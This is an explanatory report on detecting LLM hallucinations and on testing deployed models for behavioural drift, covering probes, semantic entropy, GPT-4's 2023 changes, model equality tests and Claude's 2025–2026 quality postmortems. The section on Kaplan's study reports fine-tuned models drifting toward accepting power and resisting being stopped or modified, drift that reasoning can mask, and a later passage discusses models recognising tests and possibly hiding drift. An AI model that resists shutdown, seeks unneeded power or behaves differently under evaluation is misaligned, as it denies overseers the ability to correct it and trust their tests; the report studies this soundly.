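Liang and Wang (2025), in *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models*, used the published labels to train a small neural network in place of the linear probe. They report that AUC on LongFact rose from 0.90 to 0.95, but their table gives identical figures for AUC and accuracy, which may be a mistake. At a 10% false-alarm rate, the share of false entities caught rose only from 69% to 70%.

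### Sampling several answers

Before these probes, a common approach was to ask the model the same question several times and check whether its answers agreed. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) presented the best-known version in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*. They wanted to catch what they call confabulations, wrong answers that change with irrelevant details such as the random draw during sampling. For example, a model asked about the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes named the correct protein variant and sometimes a different one.

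Their method samples several answers and groups them by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, which a language model decides. Semantic entropy is then

SE = −Σ p(c) ln p(c)

where *p(c)* is the probability of group *c*. If the token probabilities are unavailable, the share of sampled answers in each group can stand in for it. Suppose someone asks the shop's chatbot from the kettle example when the shop opened, and five samples give these answers:

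| Meaning | Sampled answers | Share | −p ln p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1987 | "1987", "In 1987", "It opened in 1987" | 0.6 | 0.31 |
| 1991 | "1991" | 0.2 | 0.32 |
| 1978 | "In 1978" | 0.2 | 0.32 |

The semantic entropy of the five answers is 0.95. It would be 0 if they all meant the same thing and 1.61 if they all had different meanings. Grouping the answers by wording instead of meaning would give 1.61, because no two are identical, even though three of them mean the same thing.

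Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on 30 combinations of models and tasks, where it averaged an AUC of 0.79. A simple probe scored 0.69, and it did worse when the test questions differed from its training questions. A year later, Obeso and colleagues found that probes outperformed the method. This may be partly because they trained their probes on thousands of labelled answers, while Farquhar and colleagues had 400 questions per dataset.

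Sampling also takes a lot of computation. Farquhar and colleagues used ten samples for each question. For long answers, they split the text into claims, wrote questions that each claim would answer, and sampled three new answers to every question. In their version, Obeso and colleagues sampled ten continuations from the point just before each entity and used GPT-4.1 to compare them. Ten continuations form 45 pairs, each pair needs a check in both directions, and a long answer can contain dozens of entities.

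### Errors that the model repeats

Sampling cannot expose an error that the model makes every time, as Farquhar and colleagues acknowledged. *The Detectability Gap* (Darshan, A and colleagues, 2026) measured how common such errors are by asking four small models each question three times. One model said all three times that Masahito Noto, a footballer, plays baseball. The researchers call an error a "ghost" if most of the samples give the same wrong answer. Depending on the dataset, ghosts made up 59% to 77% of the questions that Qwen2.5-7B got wrong and 62% to 67% of those that Llama-3.1-8B got wrong.

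Disagreement between samples separated the varied errors from correct answers with an AUC of 0.80 to 0.96. For ghosts, the AUC was 0.34 to 0.55, about as good as guessing or worse. This comparison is partly circular, because the researchers used agreement both to define ghosts and to detect them. When they measured variation in other ways, the gap was smaller but remained in all 12 combinations of model and dataset. They also took only three samples per question, so some ghosts might have varied with more samples.

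Models can make errors of this kind with high confidence. In *HACK* (2025), 9% to 43% of hallucinations on questions the models were able to answer came with high certainty. According to *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026), checking against outside evidence is the most direct way to detect confident, consistent errors.

It is less clear how well probes detect repeated errors. *From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations* (2026) argues that methods based on fixed hidden states also fail on these errors, though it also proposes a rival method. Darshan and colleagues found some useful internal signal in two models that write by gradually filling in a masked text. A detector that used only the progress of a single answer separated repeated errors from correct answers with an AUC of 0.60 to 0.79. Obeso and colleagues reported high scores but did not separate repeated errors from varied ones, so their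 results do not show how well probes detect the repeated kind.

### Speed and early warning

Probes are fast enough to run during a conversation. Salehmohamed, Thakkar and colleagues (2026), in *Weakly Supervised Distillation of Hallucination Signals into Transformer Representations*, timed five of them on Llama-2-7B as it answered questions about short passages. The model took 4.33 seconds on average to write an answer, and a probe took 1.3 to 6.7 milliseconds to score it, at most about 0.15% of the writing time. Generating ten more answers to measure semantic entropy would take about 43 seconds of computing at that speed, although a server can generate them in parallel. But the probes scored complete answers, and the researchers did not test whether a warning partway through could prevent an error.

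In *DRIFT*, Bhatnagar, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested how early a detector can warn of hallucination. Their detector can work from the model's hidden states for the question alone, before the model has written anything. With Qwen-2.5-7B on trivia questions, it reached an AUC of 0.87 from the question and 0.94 with the answer included, compared with 0.78 for semantic entropy. On a harder test whose answers involve several steps of reasoning, most of the signal was already present in the first 5% of the answer's tokens, and using the whole answer raised the AUC by only 0.049.

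The headline scores are somewhat inflated because the researchers chose the best layer separately for each dataset. With one fixed layer and training questions from a different dataset, most of the question-only scores were between 0.72 and 0.88. Bhatnagar and colleagues also say their method cannot detect systematic errors caused by incorrect training data.

### Plain confidence as a rival

Output confidence is easier to use than a probe because it needs no labelled examples or training. *Detection Without Correction* (Roy, Misra and colleagues, 2026) compared the two on 500 trivia questions and seven models. Its confidence measure combined the probabilities of the answer's tokens and adjusted for length. Confidence beat the probe by 0.02 to 0.10 AUC on all five models with 410 million parameters or more. On Qwen2.5-7B, confidence scored 0.75 and the probe 0.67.

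Obeso and colleagues' results agree with this in one case, trivia with the 8B Llama model, where entropy scored 0.94 and the linear probe 0.92, though the probe with adapters reached 0.97. On long answers from the same model, the linear probe scored 0.85 and entropy 0.74. Entropy probably works better on short answers because they contain little except the fact itself, so an uncertain token usually means an uncertain fact. In a long answer, token probabilities may combine uncertainty about the fact with uncertainty about phrasing or which fact to mention next.

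Roy and colleagues tested small models, most of them several years old, and trained each probe on only a few hundred questions. Their result is a good reason to try confidence first for short factual replies, but it is weak evidence about probes on long ones. Bhatnagar and colleagues reported favourable results, also mostly on short answers, but no comparison with plain confidence.

### From detecting an error to correcting it

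Roy and colleagues tried to correct hallucinations by *steering*, which here means pushing a model's hidden states away from the pattern that a probe finds when the model hallucinates. They calculated the difference between the average hidden states for wrong and right answers, then added or subtracted multiples of it just before the model began to answer. They tried six strengths on each of the seven models, and no wrong answer became right.

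The pattern may accompany errors without causing them, or the intervention may have been too crude, since it changed only one layer at one point. Even if steering made a model less likely to guess, it could not supply a date the model had never learned.

Other ways of correcting errors have worked better. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, used one probe to locate entities in answers from Google's Gemma-3-12B and another to estimate whether each was false. When an entity looked doubtful, the software prompted the model to keep, retract or correct it. The researchers had trained the model to do this, using further probes to score its attempts. The complete system reduced hallucinations by 58%. Of those 58 points, 10 came from the model making fewer errors to begin with and 13 from direct repairs. The remaining 35 came from placing the corrections in the text while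 the model was still writing, which made its later sentences more accurate.

The researchers work for Goodfire, a company whose business is studying the internal workings of models, so they have an interest in the result. The 58% reduction also depends on generating 32 versions of each correction and keeping the best, which takes more computation. Still, the same monitoring and corrections gave a reduction of roughly 31% with the untrained model. A warning can therefore help a model correct itself, even if steering on the same signal has no effect.

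### Customers of closed models

A probe needs the model's hidden states, but a company that uses a closed model through an API normally receives only the text, sometimes with token probabilities, so it cannot attach a probe or add adapters. The supplier could run a probe on its own servers and send a score with each token, but customers would have to trust the supplier's choice of threshold and training data.

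Customers do have some substitutes:

- They can sample several answers and count the meanings, as Farquhar and colleagues did with GPT-4 when it did not reveal its probabilities. This costs extra generations and misses repeated errors.
- If the supplier returns token probabilities, they can use output confidence. *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection* (2026) combines these probabilities with the text and entailment checks (tests of whether one passage implies another) to mark individual tokens.
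- They can ask the model whether a sentence it has just written contains a hallucination. In Obeso and colleagues' tests, this gave an AUC of 0.81 to 0.89 on trivia but only 0.58 to 0.68 on long answers. The larger model did better, so current models may well do better still.
- They can feed the answer to an open model that has a probe. This takes an extra pass through a second model, and a small open model may lack the knowledge to recognise errors by a much stronger one.

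None of these probe studies used a model larger than 70 billion parameters, so they do not show how well the method works on the strongest models of 2026.

### What an interface can do with a warning

The simplest response to a high score is to stop and say "I don't know". Obeso and colleagues tried this with Llama-3.3-70B on SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions, and stopped the answer whenever a token scored above 0.5. Accuracy on the questions that the model still answered rose from 27.9% to 50.4%, but it answered only 19.1% of them instead of 76.1%. These percentages give the following results for every 1,000 questions:

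| | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the probe | 212 | 549 | 239 |
| With the probe | 96 | 95 | 809 |

The probe removed more than four-fifths of the wrong answers and more than half of the right ones. That might be acceptable for questions about drug doses, but a chatbot that declines four out of five questions would be useless to most users.

Highlighting doubtful words is gentler because the user still gets the whole answer and can see which date or citation to look up. The software could also send only the doubtful entities to a slower search, or pass the whole question to a stronger model, as Bhatnagar and colleagues propose. Their question-only detector suits passing the question on especially well, since the switch can happen before the user has read anything.

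A warning during writing can still come slightly too late. In "born in 2002", the high score may arrive with "02", when "born in 20" is already on the screen. An interface can avoid this by showing the text a few tokens behind the model. In a sample of Llama-3.1-8B's answers, half of the marked entities were no longer than about five tokens and 90% were no longer than 13, so a 13-token delay would let the software score most entities in full before the user saw them.

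Such a delay would not have helped Jake Moffatt, because the false part of Air Canada's answer, that customers who had "already travelled" could apply, contains no invented name or date. Obeso and colleagues designed their probes to find details that are false about the world, rather than contradictions of a supplied document. They also warn that the probes can miss false relationships between real things, such as a false claim that a real senator blocked a real treaty. To check answers about refund and guarantee rules, an operator still needs to compare them with the policy.

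## GPT-4 in March and June 2023 and how outsiders test for change

Anyone can ask a chatbot the same questions on two dates and compare the answers, even without access to the model itself. By July 2023, many users were convinced that GPT-4 had got worse since its release in March, though OpenAI denied it. *How is ChatGPT's behavior changing over time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared answers from the March and June versions of GPT-4 and its predecessor, GPT-3.5, and made behavioural drift a public issue. The comparison was possible because OpenAI offered *snapshots*, dated copies of each model that customers could still use after an update.

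The first version of the study included 500 questions such as "Is 17077 prime?" GPT-4 answered 97.6% of them correctly in March and 2.4% in June. Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* described this as "a complete reversal in apparent accuracy". The headline of Confino's Fortune article (2023) gave the fall as 98% to "just 2%".

Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, pointed out that all 500 numbers were prime, and tried the same models on 500 composite (non-prime) numbers. The March version of GPT-4 called almost every number prime, and the June version called almost every number composite. In most cases neither version did the arithmetic. The March version typically listed the possible factors and then skipped to a conclusion, while the June version just answered yes or no. Because the original test contained only primes, guessing "prime"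 earned a nearly perfect score and guessing "composite" earned almost zero.

Narayanan and Kapoor objected more broadly that people had mistaken changed behaviour for lost ability. A model gets its abilities from *pre-training*, which takes months and is not repeated for the same model. Developers then regularly adjust its behaviour by *fine-tuning*, which is cheaper further training on selected examples. Fine-tuning can bring out an ability or suppress it, so a model may fail on one prompt and succeed on a slightly different one. The code test had a similar weakness, because it counted a program as a failure if the answer contained anything besides code, and the researchers had not checked whether the program itself worked.

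Chen, Zaharia and Zou later revised the study, adding composite numbers, a second score for code and several new tasks. These are the revised results for GPT-4:

| Task | March 2023 | June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Telling primes from composites | 84% correct | 51% correct |
| Programs that ran exactly as delivered | 52% | 10% |
| Programs that passed once extra text was removed | 52% | 70% |
| US medical licensing questions | 86.6% correct | 82.4% correct |
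| Questions that needed several Wikipedia searches | 1.2% correct | 37.8% correct |
| Opinion-poll questions that it answered | 97.6% | 22.1% |
| Sensitive questions that it answered | 21% | 5% |

The code result supports the critics. In June, GPT-4 put formatting marks around its programs, which made them fail in the automatic checker, but the programs themselves were better than in March. In the Wikipedia test, formatting hurt the March version instead. The search software expected replies in a fixed layout, and in at least one case it could not read a correct answer from the March version.

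The prime-number result is less clear-cut. A model that called every number composite would score about 50% on an even mix, close to the June result. But the March version can't have called every number prime. If half the numbers were composite and it did as well on the primes as before, it must have got about 70% of the composites right. Narayanan and Kapoor had used only composites with no factor below 30, while the revised test included easier ones such as 4,323, which is divisible by 3. The March version got 4,323 wrong because it incorrectly found a remainder when dividing by 3.

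In a related task, Chen, Zaharia and Zou asked the models to count "happy numbers", which reach 1 if you keep replacing a number with the sum of its squared digits. Telling GPT-4 to reason step by step raised its score from 27.0% to 83.6% in March, but only from 32.0% to 35.2% in June. Without the instruction, the June version did slightly better than the March version. This suggests that GPT-4 had mostly stopped responding to the instruction, a change in behaviour that may have left its arithmetic intact.

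Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledged that the distinction made little practical difference to a company that had built a product on GPT-4. Its software could break either way. The developer Willison (2023) doubted that GPT-4 had got worse, but he complained that nobody could build dependable software on a platform that changed every few months without release notes.

### How often a version disagrees with itself

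Chen, Zaharia and Zou also measured how much answers varied when the model version stayed the same. They gave GPT-3.5 a survey of 1,506 multiple-choice opinion questions, and 27% of its answers differed between the March and June versions. Between two runs of the same version, 2.8% of answers differed for March and 7.0% for June. Chance therefore explains only a small part of the 27%.

Kaplan calls these two figures the closest published counterpart to his own null test. They apply only to GPT-3.5 choosing from a list of opinions, so they can't serve as a noise level for GPT-4's programs or a support chatbot's free-text answers.

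Suppose an operator runs 500 prompts on an old and a new version of a model, and 9% of the answers differ in meaning. Two separate runs of the old version differ on 7%. The usual test for a difference between two proportions is

z = (0.09 − 0.07) / √(0.08 × 0.92 × (1/500 + 1/500)) ≈ 1.2

where 0.08 is the average of the two rates. If nothing had changed, z would fall outside the range from −1.96 to 1.96 only about 5% of the time. A value of 1.2 is well inside it, so these results do not show a change. They do not rule one out either. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of two percentage points, the operator would need about 2,900 prompts. For the GPT-3.5 survey, the same calculation with 27% and 7% gives a z of almost 15.

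### Building a fixed test set and comparing answers in pairs

As the prime-number episode shows, a fixed test set with yes-or-no questions should include plenty where the correct answer is yes and plenty where it is no. The shop in the kettle example would need test cases for customers whose guarantee has expired as well as for those still covered, or a chatbot that always says yes would get full marks. Content and format need separate scores, because a correct answer in the wrong layout needs a different fix from a wrong answer. The operator should run every prompt several times on a schedule and store the full answers with the date, model name and settings.

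A change in the average score can understate how many answers changed. GPT-4's score on the medical questions fell by 4.2 points, but 12.2% of its answers were different in June. At most, about 8.2% went from right to wrong and 4.0% from wrong to right.

A *paired comparison* uses this extra information by comparing the two answers to each question, which removes the noise caused by some questions being harder than others. In a hypothetical 500-question exam with exactly those rates, 41 answers get worse and 20 get better. Comparing the overall scores (433 and 412 correct) as if they came from unrelated exams gives a z of about 1.8, which is inconclusive. The paired test leaves out the 439 questions whose marks did not change and checks whether the other 61 split more unevenly than coin tosses would. Its z is (41 − 20) / √61, or about 2.7, which is good evidence of a decline.

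### Testing whether two sets of answers come from one model

Both methods above need someone to judge whether answers are right or equivalent. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) avoids this by using a *two-sample test*, which checks only whether two sets of answers could have come from the same model with the same settings.

The tester sends the same prompts to a reference model and to the service under test, and collects several answers from each. The similarity of two answers is the number of positions at which they have the same token or character. The test then calculates

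distance = average similarity within set A + average similarity within set B − 2 × average similarity between A and B

If two answers from the same set match in 30 positions on average, and so do two answers from different sets, the distance is 30 + 30 − 60 = 0. If answers from different sets match in only 20 positions on average, the distance is 30 + 30 − 40 = 20. To find out how large a distance chance alone could produce, the tester can pool all the answers, split them at random into two new sets, recalculate the distance, and repeat this many times.

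Long answers rarely repeat word for word, so Gao and colleagues' measure gives partial credit for similar wording. With 25 prompts and ten answers to each, it detected a typical alteration 77.4% of the time. The alterations included *quantisation*, which stores a model's numbers less precisely to save money, and watermarks hidden in the choice of words. More than half the time, the measure also detected that Llama-3 8B had been fine-tuned for 42 steps on computer code, even though the test prompts were Wikipedia passages. An operator may therefore notice an update without guessing which topics it affected.

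In summer 2024 the researchers tested 31 *endpoints*, each of them one company's paid service for one of four Llama models. Meta publishes these models, so the researchers could run the originals for comparison. Eleven endpoints gave answers that were detectably different from the original model's, including every endpoint tested from the AI search company Perplexity. Some endpoints were further from the original than a different model would have been. Each test cost less than a dollar. Liang co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed, though the researchers did not share the work with any of the providers before publication.

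A failed test does not mean that a service is worse. Differences in wording were only moderately related to differences in accuracy on a programming test, and a provider might have good reasons for the change. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) used the same test on resellers that claim to offer official models and found that one reseller's GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 differed from the originals on maths and science questions. It also warns that passing would not certify a service, because the test covers only the prompts the tester tried.

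Nobody outside OpenAI or Anthropic can run an original copy of their closed models. Customers can instead compare a model's new answers with its earlier ones, but they have to collect the earlier answers before the model changes.

### Cheap tests that can run every hour

Collecting hundreds of answers every hour from every model would still be expensive. Some services return the probability of each possible token, and in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) use these probabilities to test for change. They request a single token of output many times and compare the average logarithm of each token's probability. They use averages because the probabilities vary slightly even when the model hasn't changed. The test can detect a single step of fine-tuning, at a thousandth of the cost of earlier methods.

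*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes a test that doesn't need the probabilities. The tester looks for prompts where the first token of the answer varies between two options even at temperature zero, as in the Feynman example, where "Queens" and "New York City" were nearly tied. A slight change in the model is enough to break such a tie. If each token used to appear half the time and one of them now appears every time, the tester can detect the change from a few one-token answers.

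The researchers found a suitable prompt for this method on only 53 of the 93 endpoints they started with. They monitored those 53 for 23 days, taking three samples per prompt each day, and found eight lasting changes. Hourly checks would cost about $0.52 per endpoint per year.

These tests are so sensitive that they will probably detect many changes no customer would notice. An operator could run one every hour and start the slower fixed test set only when the hourly test detects a change.

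### Kaplan's calibrated instrument

Kaplan's October 2026 study examines a harder kind of drift, changes in a model's willingness to do harmful things. He treats the test as a measuring instrument and asks how small a change it can detect. This requires a null test, which should read zero, and a series of models that have changed by known amounts.

His test has three groups of questions, which he calls batteries. The first has 30 questions about whether the model would turn down money, access or influence that its task does not require. The second has 30 about whether it would accept being stopped or modified. Each of these 60 questions comes in six wordings, which he counts as one question in the statistics because the answers tend to agree. The third battery has 35 plainly harmful requests from a public benchmark. A separate language model classifies the answers.

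To create known changes, Kaplan fine-tuned two small open models, Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B, on 6,000 medical questions with answers. He varied the share of subtly harmful answers from none to all and called this share the dose. He always used the model trained only on correct answers as the baseline, to separate the effect of the harmful content from that of fine-tuning itself. This mattered because training on correct medical advice alone lowered Llama's refusal rate on harmful requests by 19 percentage points.

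In the null test, each of 40 model versions and settings answered every question twice. On the self-interest questions, the two runs typically differed by about three points, and the difference was statistically significant in two of the 40 cases, the number expected by chance. Most of the noise came from the models' randomness and only 2% to 16% from the classifier, so asking more questions improves precision more than using a better classifier would.

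The smallest change that the test could detect 80% of the time was about three points for self-interest with Qwen's step-by-step reasoning switched on. It was roughly 6.5 to 11 points for Qwen with reasoning off and for Llama. For the short list of harmful requests it was 11 to 23 points, so the test could miss a fairly serious decline. A tester needs four times as many questions to halve any of these figures.

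Kaplan then found that reasoning could hide the drift. The table shows, in percentage points, how much less often each model gave the acceptable answer to the self-interest questions than the version trained on correct advice.

| Harmful share of training answers | Qwen, reasoning on | Qwen, reasoning off | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | 4.7 | not tested |
| 50% | 0.9 | 15.0 | not tested |
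| 75% | 1.2 | 30.4 | 18.6 |
| 90% | 8.7 | 36.1 | 26.5 |
| 100% | 12.1 | 42.9 | 30.6 |

With reasoning on, Qwen appeared unaffected by training data that was three-quarters harmful, but with reasoning off it drifted by 30 points. The gap was similar on new medical questions, where the same training led to harmful advice in 2% of answers with reasoning on and 42% with it off.

A short stretch of reasoning hid most of this drift. At the 75% dose, 256 tokens of reasoning, usually cut off before the model had finished, reduced the self-interest drift from 21 points to five. When Kaplan replaced the reasoning with repeated dots or a repeated sentence, the drift fell from 23 points to 15, although that result is less certain. One possible explanation is that the training examples contained no reasoning and so mainly changed how the model answers directly. Another is that reasoning lets the model's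 original safety training take effect. The model does not seem to have been hiding bad intentions, since its reasoning was acceptable about as often as its answers.

Operators often shorten or switch off reasoning to save time and money. If the shop tested its chatbot with full reasoning and then ran it with none, the test would be a poor guide to the answers its customers get. Kaplan recommends testing both ways and reporting the setting. He also recommends scoring each kind of behaviour separately, because in a preliminary run the overall score did not clearly change while the self-interest score fell by about 18 points.

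Kaplan's study used two small models and tested drift that he caused on purpose, not drift from a supplier's update. The results for most doses come from a single training run. Nobody knows yet whether reasoning hides drift as thoroughly in the much larger models that companies normally use.

### ChatGPT-5 tested twice under one name

*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) provides the real-world case that Kaplan's study lacks. It tested how ChatGPT responds to people who show signs of mania or believe in conspiracies. Another model, Kimi K2, played the user in 20-turn conversations. Graders recorded four harmful behaviours, such as reinforcing a delusion, and four helpful ones, such as suggesting outside help, and rated each instance from 1 to 3.

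The reversal that Kaplan cites comes from comparing their October 2025 tests with those from August. Both used the model name gpt-5-chat-latest and the same 14 opening messages. The model's harmful behaviours outweighed its helpful ones by about ten to one in August, but the helpful ones were clearly ahead in October.

Fourteen conversations per date is a small sample, and the researchers did not run a null test by repeating the conversations on the same day. But they also tested GPT-4o on both dates, and its results stayed roughly the same. If the change had come from the simulated user or the grading, GPT-4o's scores would probably have moved too, so the model behind the GPT-5 name had very likely changed. Such a change is possible because, according to OpenAI's documentation, the name points to whichever GPT-5 snapshot ChatGPT currently uses.

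Kirgis and colleagues also found that tests run through the API, which lets software send requests to a model, can give a misleading picture of the app. GPT-4o's score for harmful behaviour was 12.7 per turn through the API and 7.4 in the ChatGPT app, where it also suggested outside help about 40 times as often. The app may add its own instructions and filters, or pass sensitive conversations to a different model. Outsiders nearly always test through the API because it is cheaper and easier to automate. The researchers had assistants copy messages into the app by hand to find out what ordinary users experience.

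### Pinned versions and update gates

An operator can avoid some unexpected changes by *version pinning*, which means requesting a dated snapshot instead of a name like gpt-5-chat-latest. In principle, the model then stays the same until the operator switches. But suppliers eventually withdraw old snapshots, and in 2023 Narayanan and Kapoor complained that OpenAI kept them for only a few months.

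Pinning also does not keep the software that runs the model from changing, and faults in such software caused drops in the quality of Anthropic's Claude in 2025 and 2026. Żatuchin (2026), in *The Dice Roll Method*, therefore recommends testing pinned snapshots for drift by comparing answers from different periods. Such tests can easily go wrong. He had to correct the first version of his paper, partly because one drift test used a column that only counted the word "Research" in each answer.

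An *update gate* can block a new version until it passes the operator's tests. Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) propose in *Test Before You Deploy* that operators first write down what the model must do, then group their test prompts by the kind of harm a failure would cause and set a pass mark for each group. Their example is a programming assistant that must pass more than 95% of its database tests, follow the required data format every time and produce no security faults. Separate pass marks prevent an improvement in one group from hiding a failure in another. The shop could require every answer about the length of its guarantee to be correct and set a lower pass mark for tone.

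Chishti and colleagues tried the idea by hand on seven Claude models, with 25 prompts and three to five runs of each. Password and database tasks stayed stable across models, while tasks requiring structured data often broke. Sonnet 4 wrote a database function that passed every test, then failed a safety check on the same task the next day. They suspect an unannounced change, but with so few runs the difference could easily have been chance.

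They admit that they set their pass marks by intuition, which is risky when the test is small. With 25 prompts run once each and a 95% pass mark, two bad answers are enough to fail, so a model that gives an acceptable answer 97% of the time would fail about one time in six. The operator can run each prompt more times, or use the null test to set a pass mark that an unchanged model would rarely miss.

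A gate works only if the operator can refuse the update. When a supplier changes a model under the same name, customers are already using the new version by the time any test can run. The operator can then adjust its system prompt or switch to a different model, but it can restore the earlier version only if the supplier still offers it.

### Models that recognise a test

A fixed test set gives misleading results if the model can tell it from real use and behaves differently. Kaplan had two AI judges rate how much his questions looked like a test, and the average rating was 6 out of 7. The questions that looked most like tests did not drift more or less than the others, so recognition probably did not distort his results. But he did not study models that hide drift on purpose, and no test based on answers alone can reliably catch one. He also mentions an outside evaluator that declined to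 give a verdict on a model's alignment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation.

Questions about whether a model would accept more power are easy to recognise as tests. This is less of a problem for an operator checking a support chatbot for ordinary drift, because a test question about a broken kettle could pass for a real one. For more sensitive behaviour, Kaplan suggests drawing test questions unpredictably from real use. Outsiders rarely have records of real conversations, but the companies that run chatbots store many of them. OpenAI and Anthropic replay past conversations to new models, partly because these are harder to recognise as tests.

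## Claude's quality drops of 2025 and 2026

Unlike outside testers, Anthropic can inspect the servers, software and records behind its Claude models. It still needed weeks to explain two periods in which Claude gave worse answers, one in August and September 2025 and the other in March and April 2026. After each, it published a *postmortem*, an engineering account of what failed and why. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) covers the first period, and *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* covers the second. Each traces the problem to three overlapping faults in the software around the models.

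| Fault | Started | Repaired | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | 5 August 2025 | 4 September | Sonnet 4 |
| Corrupted tokens | 25 August 2025 | 2 September | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 |
| Compiler fault that dropped the likeliest token | 25 or 26 August 2025 | 4 September (Haiku 3.5), 12 September (Opus 3) | Haiku 3.5, possibly Opus 3 and Sonnet 4 |
| Lower default reasoning effort | 4 March 2026 | 7 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
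| Repeated deletion of earlier reasoning | 26 March 2026 | 10 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Limit on the length of answers | 16 April 2026 | 20 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 |

### Wrong servers and wrong tokens in 2025

On 5 August 2025, Anthropic's system began sending some short requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for requests of up to a million tokens. These servers gave worse answers, for reasons Anthropic does not explain. The misrouting affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first. On 29 August, a routine change to load balancing, which distributes requests among servers, misrouted more short requests, and the share reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August.

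About 30% of users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server during this period. Routing was "sticky", meaning that follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first, so some users got one poor answer after another while others noticed nothing. Customers who reached Claude through other companies' clouds were less affected. Misrouting peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's service and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's.

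The second fault came from a wrong setting on the servers that use TPUs, Google's AI chips. It occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear, so the answer to an English question might have a Thai greeting in the middle, or generated code might contain an obvious syntax error.

The compiler fault did the reverse and removed the token with the highest probability. Suppose the chatbot is about to state the length of the shop's guarantee, and the model gives "two" a probability of 95%, "three" 3% and "one" 2%. If the fault removes "two", the software will pick "three" 60% of the time.

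This fault's history goes back to December 2024, when engineers noticed that Claude sometimes dropped the most likely token and added a workaround. Claude's probabilities are 16-bit numbers, but the compiler, which translates the model's code into instructions for the chip, converted some of them to 32 bits to save time. Different steps of the calculation could then identify different tokens as the most likely. In August 2025 the engineers fixed this mismatch and removed the workaround, which seemed unnecessary by then. The workaround had been hiding another fault in a shortcut for finding the most likely tokens quickly. The shortcut sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only for certain batch sizes and model configurations.

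Because batch sizes vary with traffic, the same prompt could work once and fail the next time. The fault also appeared or disappeared depending on whether debugging tools were running. Anthropic eventually replaced the shortcut with an exact calculation and accepted a small loss of efficiency.

### Why Anthropic took so long to find the faults

Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic opened an investigation only late in the month, when the complaints had become more frequent and persistent. *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic's public status log of the incident, records the later steps. On 9 September the company announced it had resolved two separate faults and was still looking into complaints about Opus 4.1. Three days later it added Opus 3 to the list of affected models. It closed the incident on 17 September, 43 days after the misrouting began.

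Anthropic ran benchmarks and safety tests, had engineers try new versions by hand, and released changes to small groups first, but none of this caught the faults. One reason, according to Anthropic, is that Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. A benchmark that grades only the finished program can record a success even if Claude produced a bad token and had to correct for it along the way. The company also admits that it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations.

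The complaints were confusing because each fault had different symptoms and hit different platforms at different rates. At first they looked like normal variation in user feedback. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with that day's change to load balancing, which seemed routine. Anthropic's privacy rules caused further delay because they restrict engineers' access to conversations, particularly those users have not submitted as feedback. The engineers therefore often could not look at the bad answers they were trying to explain.

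### Measuring the affected slice alone

A fault in 0.8% of requests barely moves an overall score. Suppose that 5% of a chatbot's answers normally fail a check, and that a fault raises this to 25% among the requests it affects. (Anthropic published no failure rates, so these are hypothetical.) The overall failure rate becomes

0.992 × 5% + 0.008 × 25% = 5.16%

To detect the change, an operator has to grade enough answers from before and after it. The approximate number in each group is

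n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two failure rates. The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, as in the GPT-4 section, and the 0.84 sets the power (the chance of detecting a real change of this size) at 80%.

| Answers compared | Failure rates | Graded answers per group |
|---|---|---|
| All traffic, with 0.8% of requests affected | 5.00% and 5.16% | about 295,000 |
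| All traffic, with 16% affected | 5.0% and 8.2% | about 940 |
| The affected slice and normal traffic | 5% and 25% | about 46 |

Microsoft's example grades ten answers an hour. At that rate, grading 295,000 answers would take more than three years, and grading 46 would take less than five hours. The middle row may help explain why the complaints became hard to ignore after 29 August. The formula is only rough for a group of 46, where two or three failures would be normal, and an exact test would need somewhat more answers.

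These figures assume perfect grading. With the hypothetical checker from the Air Canada section, which catches 80% of bad answers and wrongly flags 5% of good ones, the first comparison would need about 875,000 answers and the last about 91.

An operator does not know which slice will fail, so it has to watch many. If it compares 100 slices at the 5% level, it will get about five false alarms per round even when nothing has changed. Dividing the significance level by 100 keeps the chance of any false alarm in a round at about 5%, but raises the sample from 46 to about 110 answers per slice. The total for all 100 slices is then 11,000 answers, a small fraction of 295,000.

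Slicing works only if the log has the right labels. For the 2025 faults, the useful labels were the model, the kind of chip and the server group that handled the request. These labels contain none of the user's text, so engineers could probably have used them without breaking Anthropic's privacy rules. They could have found the misrouting without grading any answers, by counting short requests on long-context servers, but only if someone had thought to make that count.

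### Three product changes in 2026

The faults of 2026 affected Claude Code and two related products but not Anthropic's API, so a tester comparing Claude's answers through the API would not have detected them.

When Claude Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026, Claude Code used it at high *reasoning effort*, a setting that controls how much the model reasons before it answers. Some users waited so long that the program seemed to have frozen. On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default to medium and announced the change in the product. Its tests beforehand had shown slightly worse results and much shorter waits on most tasks, but the company misjudged how much users would mind the decline. Users soon complained that Claude Code seemed less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to find, but most people kept the default, so the company raised it on 7 April.

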